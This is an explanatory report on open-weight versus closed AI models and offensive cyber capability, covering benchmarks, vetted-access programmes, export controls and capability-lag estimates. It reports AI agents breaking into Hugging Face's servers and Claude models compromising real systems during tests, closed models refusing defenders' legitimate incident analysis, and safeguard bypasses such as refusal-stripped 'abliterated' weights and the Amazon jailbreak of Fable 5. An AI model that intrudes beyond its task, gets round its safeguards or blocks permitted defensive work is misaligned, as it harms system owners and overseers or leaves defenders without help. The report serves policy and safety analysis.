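# Open-weight AI models and the spread of advanced hacking capabilities

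## Open weights, closed models and the hacking skills at issue

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and people can use the model only through a service the developer controls. The strongest models of both kinds can now find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them to break into computers, so the decision to publish or withhold weights affects everyone who runs software.

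In April 2026 the US company Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public, in large part because it could find previously unknown flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (AWS, 2026) announced it to cloud customers on those terms on 7 April. In August the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.3 and published its weights. Anthropic tested the new model against its own. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reported that, on one benchmark of attack-building, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On that benchmark at least, anyone could download a model of similar strength less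 than five months after the restricted release.

### Weights and control

Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until they represent what the model knows, as CBS News explained in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Training is long and costly, but anyone can download the published weights for free. They can then run the model on private machines, copy it, share it, or train it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes "open-weight" from "open-source" because many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or parts of the code. Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild such a model from scratch. This makes little difference for misuse, since altering a model requires only the weights.

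Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's service, so the developer can watch for misuse, screen requests and answers with classifiers (programs that flag harmful content), ban accounts, fix safeguards that people have bypassed and, as a last resort, take the model offline. In 2026, after finding people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used its findings to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News.

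Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses these powers over every copy that others download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested the hacking skills of advanced models since 2023, calls the loss permanent. The developer can still police the version it hosts and publish a safer successor, but the old files keep working wherever someone has stored them. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the published weights, but AISI notes that anyone who has the weights can often undo it easily. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made the same point when it assessed GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. It said that users who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards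 resist cunning prompts. A search for "abliterated", the usual label for versions without refusals, returns more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face, the main public library of open models.

Licence terms offer weak protection too. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. A developer can therefore change everyone's copy only before release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls.

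### The stages of an attack

"Hacking" is a loose word for several kinds of work, and a model may do one of them well and the next one badly.

An attack on software often starts with finding a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make the software do what its owner does not allow. A vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, and so have not fixed, is called a zero-day. The attacker then has to confirm that the flaw is real, because many suspected flaws turn out to be harmless or out of reach. A proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw on demand, confirms it. Open models already do well at this stage. The Israeli firm A Security gave seven models the same 100 leads in web applications it had generated for the test, each with 14 planted vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported that the open-weight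 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted vulnerabilities in every run, and that only GLM-5.3 found every one at least once over three runs. Five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI did no better. But the leads spared the models part of the search, and the firm did not test any Anthropic models.

A proof of concept shows that a flaw exists. An exploit is a program or input that uses the flaw to cause an actual breach. Building one takes a different skill, because the attacker has to combine limited unauthorized abilities, such as reading or overwriting a piece of memory, until they give control of the program. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can trigger a flaw without being able to exploit it. The paper reports results on ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd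 that uses 41 long-fixed vulnerabilities in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives the flawed version and the fix, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. Every model tested could trigger the flaws. Only models since Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) made any progress in building on them inside V8's protective sandbox, and only Mythos Preview could reliably escape the sandbox. Mythos Preview took full control of V8 for 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities, and no other model did so for any of them under the same conditions. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, though the benchmark's makers checked the results.

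The ranking would have been different a month earlier or later, but the steps between the tiers would have been the same. A test of whether models can trigger flaws would have ranked all of these systems equally.

Even full control of V8 gives an attacker control of only a single browser tab. To reach the rest of the computer, the attacker usually has to chain exploits, using each one to make the next possible. Cheng and colleagues write that Mythos Preview worried Anthropic most because it could both build the parts of such a chain and combine them into a complete attack.

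The attacker then has to get the exploit to a real target. Staff at the research group Epoch AI, for example, used GLM-5.3 to make a web page that could steal files from visitors using the Firefox browser. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that a criminal would still have to plant such a page where victims come across it. Many break-ins need no exploit of this kind. When Claude models got into real systems during tests that should have had no internet connection, they used basic techniques such as guessing or abusing weak passwords, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A model can therefore be dangerous at this stage even if it is not good at writing exploits.

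Once inside, the attacker moves from the first machine to others, towards valuable data or controls. Evaluators study this stage on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Compared with closed models, open models have looked weaker on ranges than on short tasks that test single skills. GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on the short tasks, but on the range it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell behind a less capable Claude model on the range. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has few ranges and cannot tell whether a model stalls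 because it lacks hacking skill or because it fails to keep track of a long plan.

The range also starts with the attacker already inside the network and has no defenders who react, so it does not test whether a model would get in or how soon a security team would remove it. The evaluation company Vals addressed the first gap with simulated companies that models had to enter from outside. In its harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, a restricted OpenAI model reached 27 of 31 objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model reached 21, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a report in *Wired*.

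The last stage is the harm, such as stolen data, a ransom demand or a service outage. Simulations can include copying a target file, but they leave out the rest of the criminal's business, like finding a buyer or collecting the ransom without getting caught. Benchmark scores also can't be converted into a number of victims.

### Who gains from running the weights

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in their operations. How much these attackers gain from open weights depends on what currently limits them.

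The main obstacle for criminal groups using a closed model is the service itself, which can refuse their requests, ban them, report them to the police and keep a record of their targets. Hosting an open model themselves removes these risks and lets them fine-tune it for a particular job. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) raised the possibility of such fine-tuning with GLM-5.2. Smaller states can pay for hardware but may have neither a leading AI laboratory nor many exploit writers, and a foreign company is unlikely to admit their intelligence services to a vetted programme. Open weights let them run a model without anyone's permission. The largest powers probably gain least, since they have had exploit writers for decades. These conclusions are inferred from incentives, and there is little public evidence on which states run which models.

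Lone attackers mostly lack expertise. Kumari describes a test in which an Anthropic researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws and got back an exploit that combined them, after 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in fees. The researcher presumably knew what to ask for and how to recognise a good answer, so the test is better evidence of how much labour the model saves a skilled person than of what a beginner could do with it.

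Hardware is the other limit. That smaller version has 320 billion parameters, and Z.ai published it under the permissive MIT licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone fill 320 gigabytes of memory, roughly ten times what a top gaming graphics card holds. Compression can halve that with some loss of quality, but the model still needs a powerful server. A state or a well-funded gang can buy one, while an individual will more likely rent a machine or pay a hosting company for access. The fees are low enough that they will stop few people. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with Claude Opus, all at the developers' advertised prices. But renting brings back a third party that could notice the misuse and cut it off if it chose, so only those who own the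 machines get the full benefit of untraceable use.

Defenders also benefit from open weights. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, including Claude Opus, whose safeguards classified the work as attempted exploitation and blocked it. It then switched to open-weight models. A small security firm or an independent researcher outside the vetted programmes may well meet the same refusals. Open weights give them the same thing they give criminals, a capable model that will do the work regardless of who is using it.

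### What open weights are good for

Most people who use open models have no interest in hacking. A hospital or a bank can run one on its own premises, so that no data goes to the developer. Open models can also be much cheaper. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, though the figure is Revolut's own. Buyers also avoid depending on a single supplier, which might raise its prices or retire a model they rely on. Some research, including part of AISI's work on model safety, is impossible without the weights.

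Nobody has measured how much all this is worth in total. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models' economic effects, so they had to rely on evidence from related cases, such as an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national output in the long run.

The benefit for defence is disputed. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published an open letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights. They argued that defenders need models comparable to their attackers', and that openness lets more people find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a few days later that he doubted the further claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Both sides have commercial interests in the matter. The Hugging Face case supports the letter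 on one point, that closed services sometimes fail defenders when they are needed most, but better vetting could in principle have solved that problem too.

Some of these benefits are inseparable from the risk. Companies value open models partly because no supplier can change them or take them away, which also means that a supplier cannot stop a criminal from using one.

### From a new ability to an attack

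Whether publication leads to more successful attacks depends on a series of events, any of which may go differently. First, a closed model gains an ability, as Mythos Preview did with exploits. Its developer restricts access, giving vetted defenders a head start during which they have the ability and the general public does not. Then an open-weight model catches up. The time between the two releases is the capability lag, which AISI put at four to seven months for the models it tested in mid-2026. The head start can be shorter than the lag if a rival company sells the same ability without restriction before any open model has it.

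After that, attackers may adopt the open model, or they may keep using stolen passwords because those still work well enough. Defenders may have used the months to find flaws, write fixes and get them onto users' machines, or they may have left some of that work undone. These last two steps largely determine the marginal risk, which is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible.

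## Restricting access to a closed model

How long the head start lasts depends partly on how the developer restricts access to the closed model. The developer can keep the model in-house, give access to chosen organisations, give access to individuals after checking their identity, or sell the public a version that refuses advanced hacking work. Anthropic and OpenAI did all of these in 2026, sometimes with the same model.

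### The GPT-2 precedent

OpenAI had already tried withholding a model in 2019, though it feared fake news and spam rather than hacking. The model, GPT-2, could write several paragraphs of plausible English. In February, OpenAI published a paper describing its method and released a small version with 124 million parameters, but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

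By then two computer science graduates of Brown University had published their own copy. It came out in August, six months after OpenAI's announcement. They were able to move quickly because OpenAI's paper described the method, they could collect similar text from the public web, and the computing cost only about $50,000 by their estimate.

Anthropic has not published a recipe for Mythos Preview, and training such a model costs vastly more than training GPT-2 did. But GLM-5.3 came close to it on one exploit benchmark in less than five months, so it is not clear that secrecy and expense have given Anthropic more time than OpenAI had in 2019.

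### Project Glasswing and its partners

Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised these users up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output.

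The company said it kept everyone else out because it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It wanted to try new safeguards on a less capable Opus model first. Nolan (2026) reported at the launch that Anthropic feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It looked for organisations whose code is so widely relied on that a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. Anthropic wrote in the announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers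 and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The programme then had about 200 members, at most one in a thousand of the number Anthropic expected to need them.

Choosing members by how many people depend on their software is a sensible way to fill a limited number of places, but it excludes hospitals and town councils that only run the software. It also lets a private American company decide which countries' institutions get in. In the spring, the blogger foxphilip argued in *5 Takes on Mythos* that middle powers were losing access to a strategically important capability. The June expansion only partly addressed this, because it covers more than 15 countries but still leaves out most of the world.

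The list also failed to keep out some unauthorised users, who got into Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors. Anthropic approves organisations, but their employees and contractors handle the access, and any of them can pass it on or lose control of it. Requiring new partners to meet a security standard does not secure Anthropic's own suppliers. Still, a developer that discovers such access can shut it off, which it could not do if someone had stolen the weights.

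### Whether Mythos Preview was dangerous enough

Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the model on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the fullest public attempt to settle the question, assesses finding flaws and building exploits separately and reaches a different answer for each.

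For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch found two reasons why the models had looked equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and several older benchmarks were too nearly solved to distinguish strong models. Newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench showed the gap.

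The evidence on finding flaws is much weaker, because no benchmark that measures it is still hard enough. Glasswing's partners reported a surge of serious vulnerabilities, but Anthropic had paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large codebase. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch concluded that the model's advantage in this work probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter.

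The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5 is only weak evidence that the danger was overstated. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* lists other explanations, including working safeguards, breaches that nobody has noticed yet and criminals who are slow to change their habits. Still, AISI's tests justify only limited alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could exploit systems with weak security, but left tests on hardened networks with active monitoring for future work.

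The case for withholding the model rests on exploits, where it is fairly strong, but it will hold only until other developers have comparable models. If the trend since early 2025 had continued, leading models would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

### Selling a restricted model to the public

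On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards meant to stop customers from using it to hack infrastructure, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for such a release, and the safeguards it then released with Fable 5 were strong but imprecise.

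Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones such as a request to find vulnerabilities, and a wide "safety margin" of requests that are probably innocent. The margin limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past safeguards. A small jailbreak will usually unlock only something in the margin, while the work Anthropic most wants to prevent, such as chaining exploits, stays blocked. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Outside and internal testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and by Anthropic's account none found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

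Restricting access to a closed model disadvantages ordinary users and defenders outside the programme. The restriction is easier to justify for exploit-building than for routine bug-hunting, which weaker models already did well.

In August Anthropic let business customers of its scanning product, Claude Security, have Mythos 5 check their code without giving them direct access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), customers receive a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but cannot ask the model for an exploit. Other security companies were to build Mythos 5 into their own products on the same principle. This reaches many more people than a partner list can, but it depends on customers scanning their own code, because a list of flaws in somebody else's program would also be useful to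 an attacker.

Anthropic has kept the split between the two product lines. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners on 1 September. On 6 October Anthropic opened three tiers of verified access to security teams, all including Mythos 5.1, and moved Glasswing's members into the Specialized Access tier. According to Cycode, a software security company in the programme, Anthropic still blocks work with little or no defensive use for verified users, such as writing ransomware, but relaxes the rules for tasks that defenders also need to do, such as exploiting a vulnerability.

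Whether a model's safeguards were on came to matter more than which model it was. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete simulated attacks, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, according to Anthropic's product page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic offers this later model to vetted organisations at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

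### Checking individual users at OpenAI

OpenAI began by letting people apply for access. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added tiers for users willing to prove that they work in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Companies could request access for a whole team. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a special version of GPT-5.4, to the American and British testing bodies, CAISI and AISI, so that they could examine its abilities and safeguards.

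An individual has to pass a government ID check and a "know your customer" check like those banks use. Since 1 September individuals have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, which makes a stolen password useless by itself. Those without one revert to ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations fill in a form with their details, a contact person and their intended professional use, and accept OpenAI's additional terms. The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*.

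Offering access through an identity check lets in independent researchers whom Glasswing would probably never have invited. But the check only establishes who someone is, so a criminal with a clean record and a plausible job can pass it. Its main benefit is that a named person can be held responsible for misuse afterwards. It also shuts out honest researchers who work under a pseudonym or cannot produce an accepted document.

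OpenAI applied tighter limits to GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyber, the highest rating. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's risk framework, that level covers a model that can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full hacking abilities. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and said it would widen access and loosen the safeguards for defenders through Daybreak.

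### When safeguards refuse the defenders

Broad safeguards can hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when closed models refused its requests during its investigation of the July 2026 break-in. The traces its security team had to analyse contained real attack commands, exploit code and the files the attackers had used to control hijacked machines. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that the models' providers could not tell someone launching an attack from someone responding to one. The Stack noted that Hugging Face did not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

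The team instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 log entries. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) brought the story to a wide audience, partly because an American company had needed a Chinese model to defend itself against American ones. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model available too.

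Anthropic had a verification programme that relaxed the safeguards on its Opus models, so a company that had enrolled beforehand might have avoided the refusals. Few victims will have thought to enrol, and a company dealing with a break-in would not want to stop to apply. Vetting customers would not have prevented the attack, because all these access programmes control outside users and the attackers were OpenAI's own agents.

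### The export-control directive of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. It reached the company at 5:21 that afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it announced the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

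Accounts of the government's reason seem to conflict because Lutnick's letter to Anthropic named the risk that the law requires but did not set out facts to support it. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026) that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Bloomberg, which also saw a copy, reported in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary.

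A report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards triggered the restrictions. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit code, even its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, but if the result is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models and was a poor reason to withdraw Fable 5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

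The government eased the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, writing that the company had made "significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* noted that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of partners the government had approved. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, citing a new evaluation of the risk of diversion. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

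In return, DW reported, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, give the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing, and notify it promptly of serious jailbreaks. A new classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, by Anthropic's count, but it also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests. The government's intervention thus made the public version somewhat less useful to defenders.

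The order's legality is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces it to two powers, one over emerging technologies essential to national security and one over goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought it lacked that power.

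An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive. In its *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), the Office of Rep. Liccardo asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice rules for controlling a new technology. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to.

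## Measuring how far open models trail closed ones

Vetting customers keeps a hacking ability scarce only until an open-weight model has it too. Evaluators estimate how long that takes by measuring the capability lag, which is the number of days between the release of an open model and the release of the earliest closed model that did as well. They choose a set of tests, fix the amount of computation for each attempt, and run open and closed models under the same conditions. Two scores are rarely identical, so evaluators also have to decide how small a difference counts as a match.

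### GLM-5.2 on short tasks and on a simulated network

AISI applied this method in July 2026 to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June. It began with 70 short tasks, each testing one kind of skill, such as exploiting a flaw, working out what a compiled program does, attacking a website or breaking weak cryptography. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen suit someone technical who knows little about security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight suit an expert with more than ten.

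Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, so the lag was 131 days, or just over four months. The result is least reliable at the expert level, the hardest, because eight tasks are too few to separate strong models finely. Expert-level ability is also what would worry defenders most in a new open model.

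AISI also ran GLM-5.2 on its cyber ranges, including "The Last Ones", the simulated company network. The 32-step attack crosses four sections of the network and ends with data theft. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens and averaged the number of steps it completed. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5 overall. Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, 204 days before GLM-5.2.

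DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed closed models by five months on the short tasks and by at least seven on "The Last Ones", where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months covers both results.

### The ExploitBench ladder and Kimi K3

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 16 milestones on five levels to show how far a model gets between triggering a flaw and exploiting it. At the lowest level, the model's input only has to reach the code that the fix changed. At the second, the input has to trigger the flaw, so that the flawed version of V8 crashes or behaves differently from the fixed one. At the third, the model gains some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, and at the fourth it can read and write memory outside the sandbox. At the top level, it controls the program itself, up to running any code the attacker chooses (arbitrary code execution).

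A program grades each attempt, so a model can't pass by claiming success. The program either compares what happens in the flawed and fixed versions, or hides a random number in memory and checks whether the model's code can retrieve it. Lee and Brumley allow 300 turns per attempt, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. They rejected a dollar limit because it would penalise models whose providers charge more, and a time limit because it would penalise models on slow servers.

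CAISI reports the share of milestones a model reaches, and that percentage is easy to misread. Five of the 16 milestones are in the two lowest levels, so if all 16 apply to every vulnerability, a model that crashed V8 each time but never exploited anything could score 31%.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results of joint testing by AISI and CAISI in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Kimi K3 did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot's use of distillation may explain the weakness.

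GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint test, compared with 21.4% on the same benchmark a few weeks earlier in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Similarly, Lee and Brumley counted 18 vulnerabilities on which Mythos Preview achieved code execution, while Anthropic's own run produced 21. Differences of this size can evidently come from how the test is run, so Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain than its distance from the top score.

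On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 is less than half of the work. But Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, the best two in six and seven of ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

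How far Kimi K3 trails closed models depends on whether we measure what it usually does or what it can do at least once. An attacker who can retry cares more about what it can do at least once. If the true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. But on a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders.

### CAISI's single scale

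Evaluators cannot run every model on every test, and old tests become too easy for new models. CAISI deals with this by using item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates from one table of results how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. In CAISI's version, the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. With both measured in points, the formula is:

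p = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. Each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, as in chess ratings. How much this raises the success rate depends on the starting rate. An extra 400 points would raise a 50% success rate (odds of 1 to 1) to 91% (odds of 10 to 1), and a 1% success rate to about 9%.

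CAISI measures the lag by plotting models' abilities against their release dates and finding the closed model with the same ability as the open one. For hacking, it matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, as AISI had done using different tests. This agreement makes the four-month figure more credible, at least for short tasks.

The formula treats hacking as one ability, but CAISI's own scores suggest that it may not be. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 57.2% to 40.7% on ExploitBench but lost by 65.6% to 70.5% on CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles. A combined rating puts the two models close together, although Mythos Preview is much better at the skill that led Anthropic to restrict access. Kimi K3's rating has a larger margin of error than the other models' ratings because CAISI had only its ExploitBench result to work with.

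### Why the estimates range from four to eight months

Several other groups have estimated the lag in hacking ability. Lyptus Research, in a study reported by The Decoder, compared models by the length of task they could complete, using 291 tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, dated 16 October 2026 on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, used an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI in vulnerability research that has not yet been peer-reviewed, took the models that had set records on twelve security benchmarks since 2024. They fitted one trend for closed models and one for open models, and measured the time gap between them.

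| Source | Open-weight models | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | AISI's hacking tests | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks and cyber ranges | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four benchmarks on one scale | About 4 |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Models up to early 2026 | 291 tasks | 5.7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's index | 6 to 7 |
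| Lbath and colleagues | Record-setters since 2024 | Twelve benchmarks | About 8 (5.4 to 10.0) |

The studies disagree partly because they cover different periods. If the lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, as AISI's two figures suggest, an average going back to 2024 will show a longer lag than a measurement of the newest model. The results also depend on the tests. For the same model, GLM-5.3, Barry found a lag of six to seven months, while CAISI found about four.

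CAISI and Epoch AI also disagree about whether open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 as four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. Epoch AI estimates that the general lag has averaged four months since January 2026, which is shorter than its estimate for hacking. It is therefore unclear from the published figures whether open-weight developers find hacking harder or easier to copy than other skills.

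Lbath and colleagues also measured the gap using reports of work on real software. For each task, they noted when an AI system first did it without human help and with mostly correct results, and when a system built on an open-weight model first did the same. The delay was 9.9 months for both finding and confirming vulnerabilities, and 13.7 months for results as accurate as an expert's.

They treat these delays as upper bounds, because a model counts only after someone has used it on real software and published the results. The 13.7-month delay ends in October 2026 with a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro on a company's production code, in which 94.5% of the reported flaws proved real. DeepSeek had released the model in April, so much of the final half-year reflects when researchers published their work. An attacker could have used the model during those months without telling anyone.

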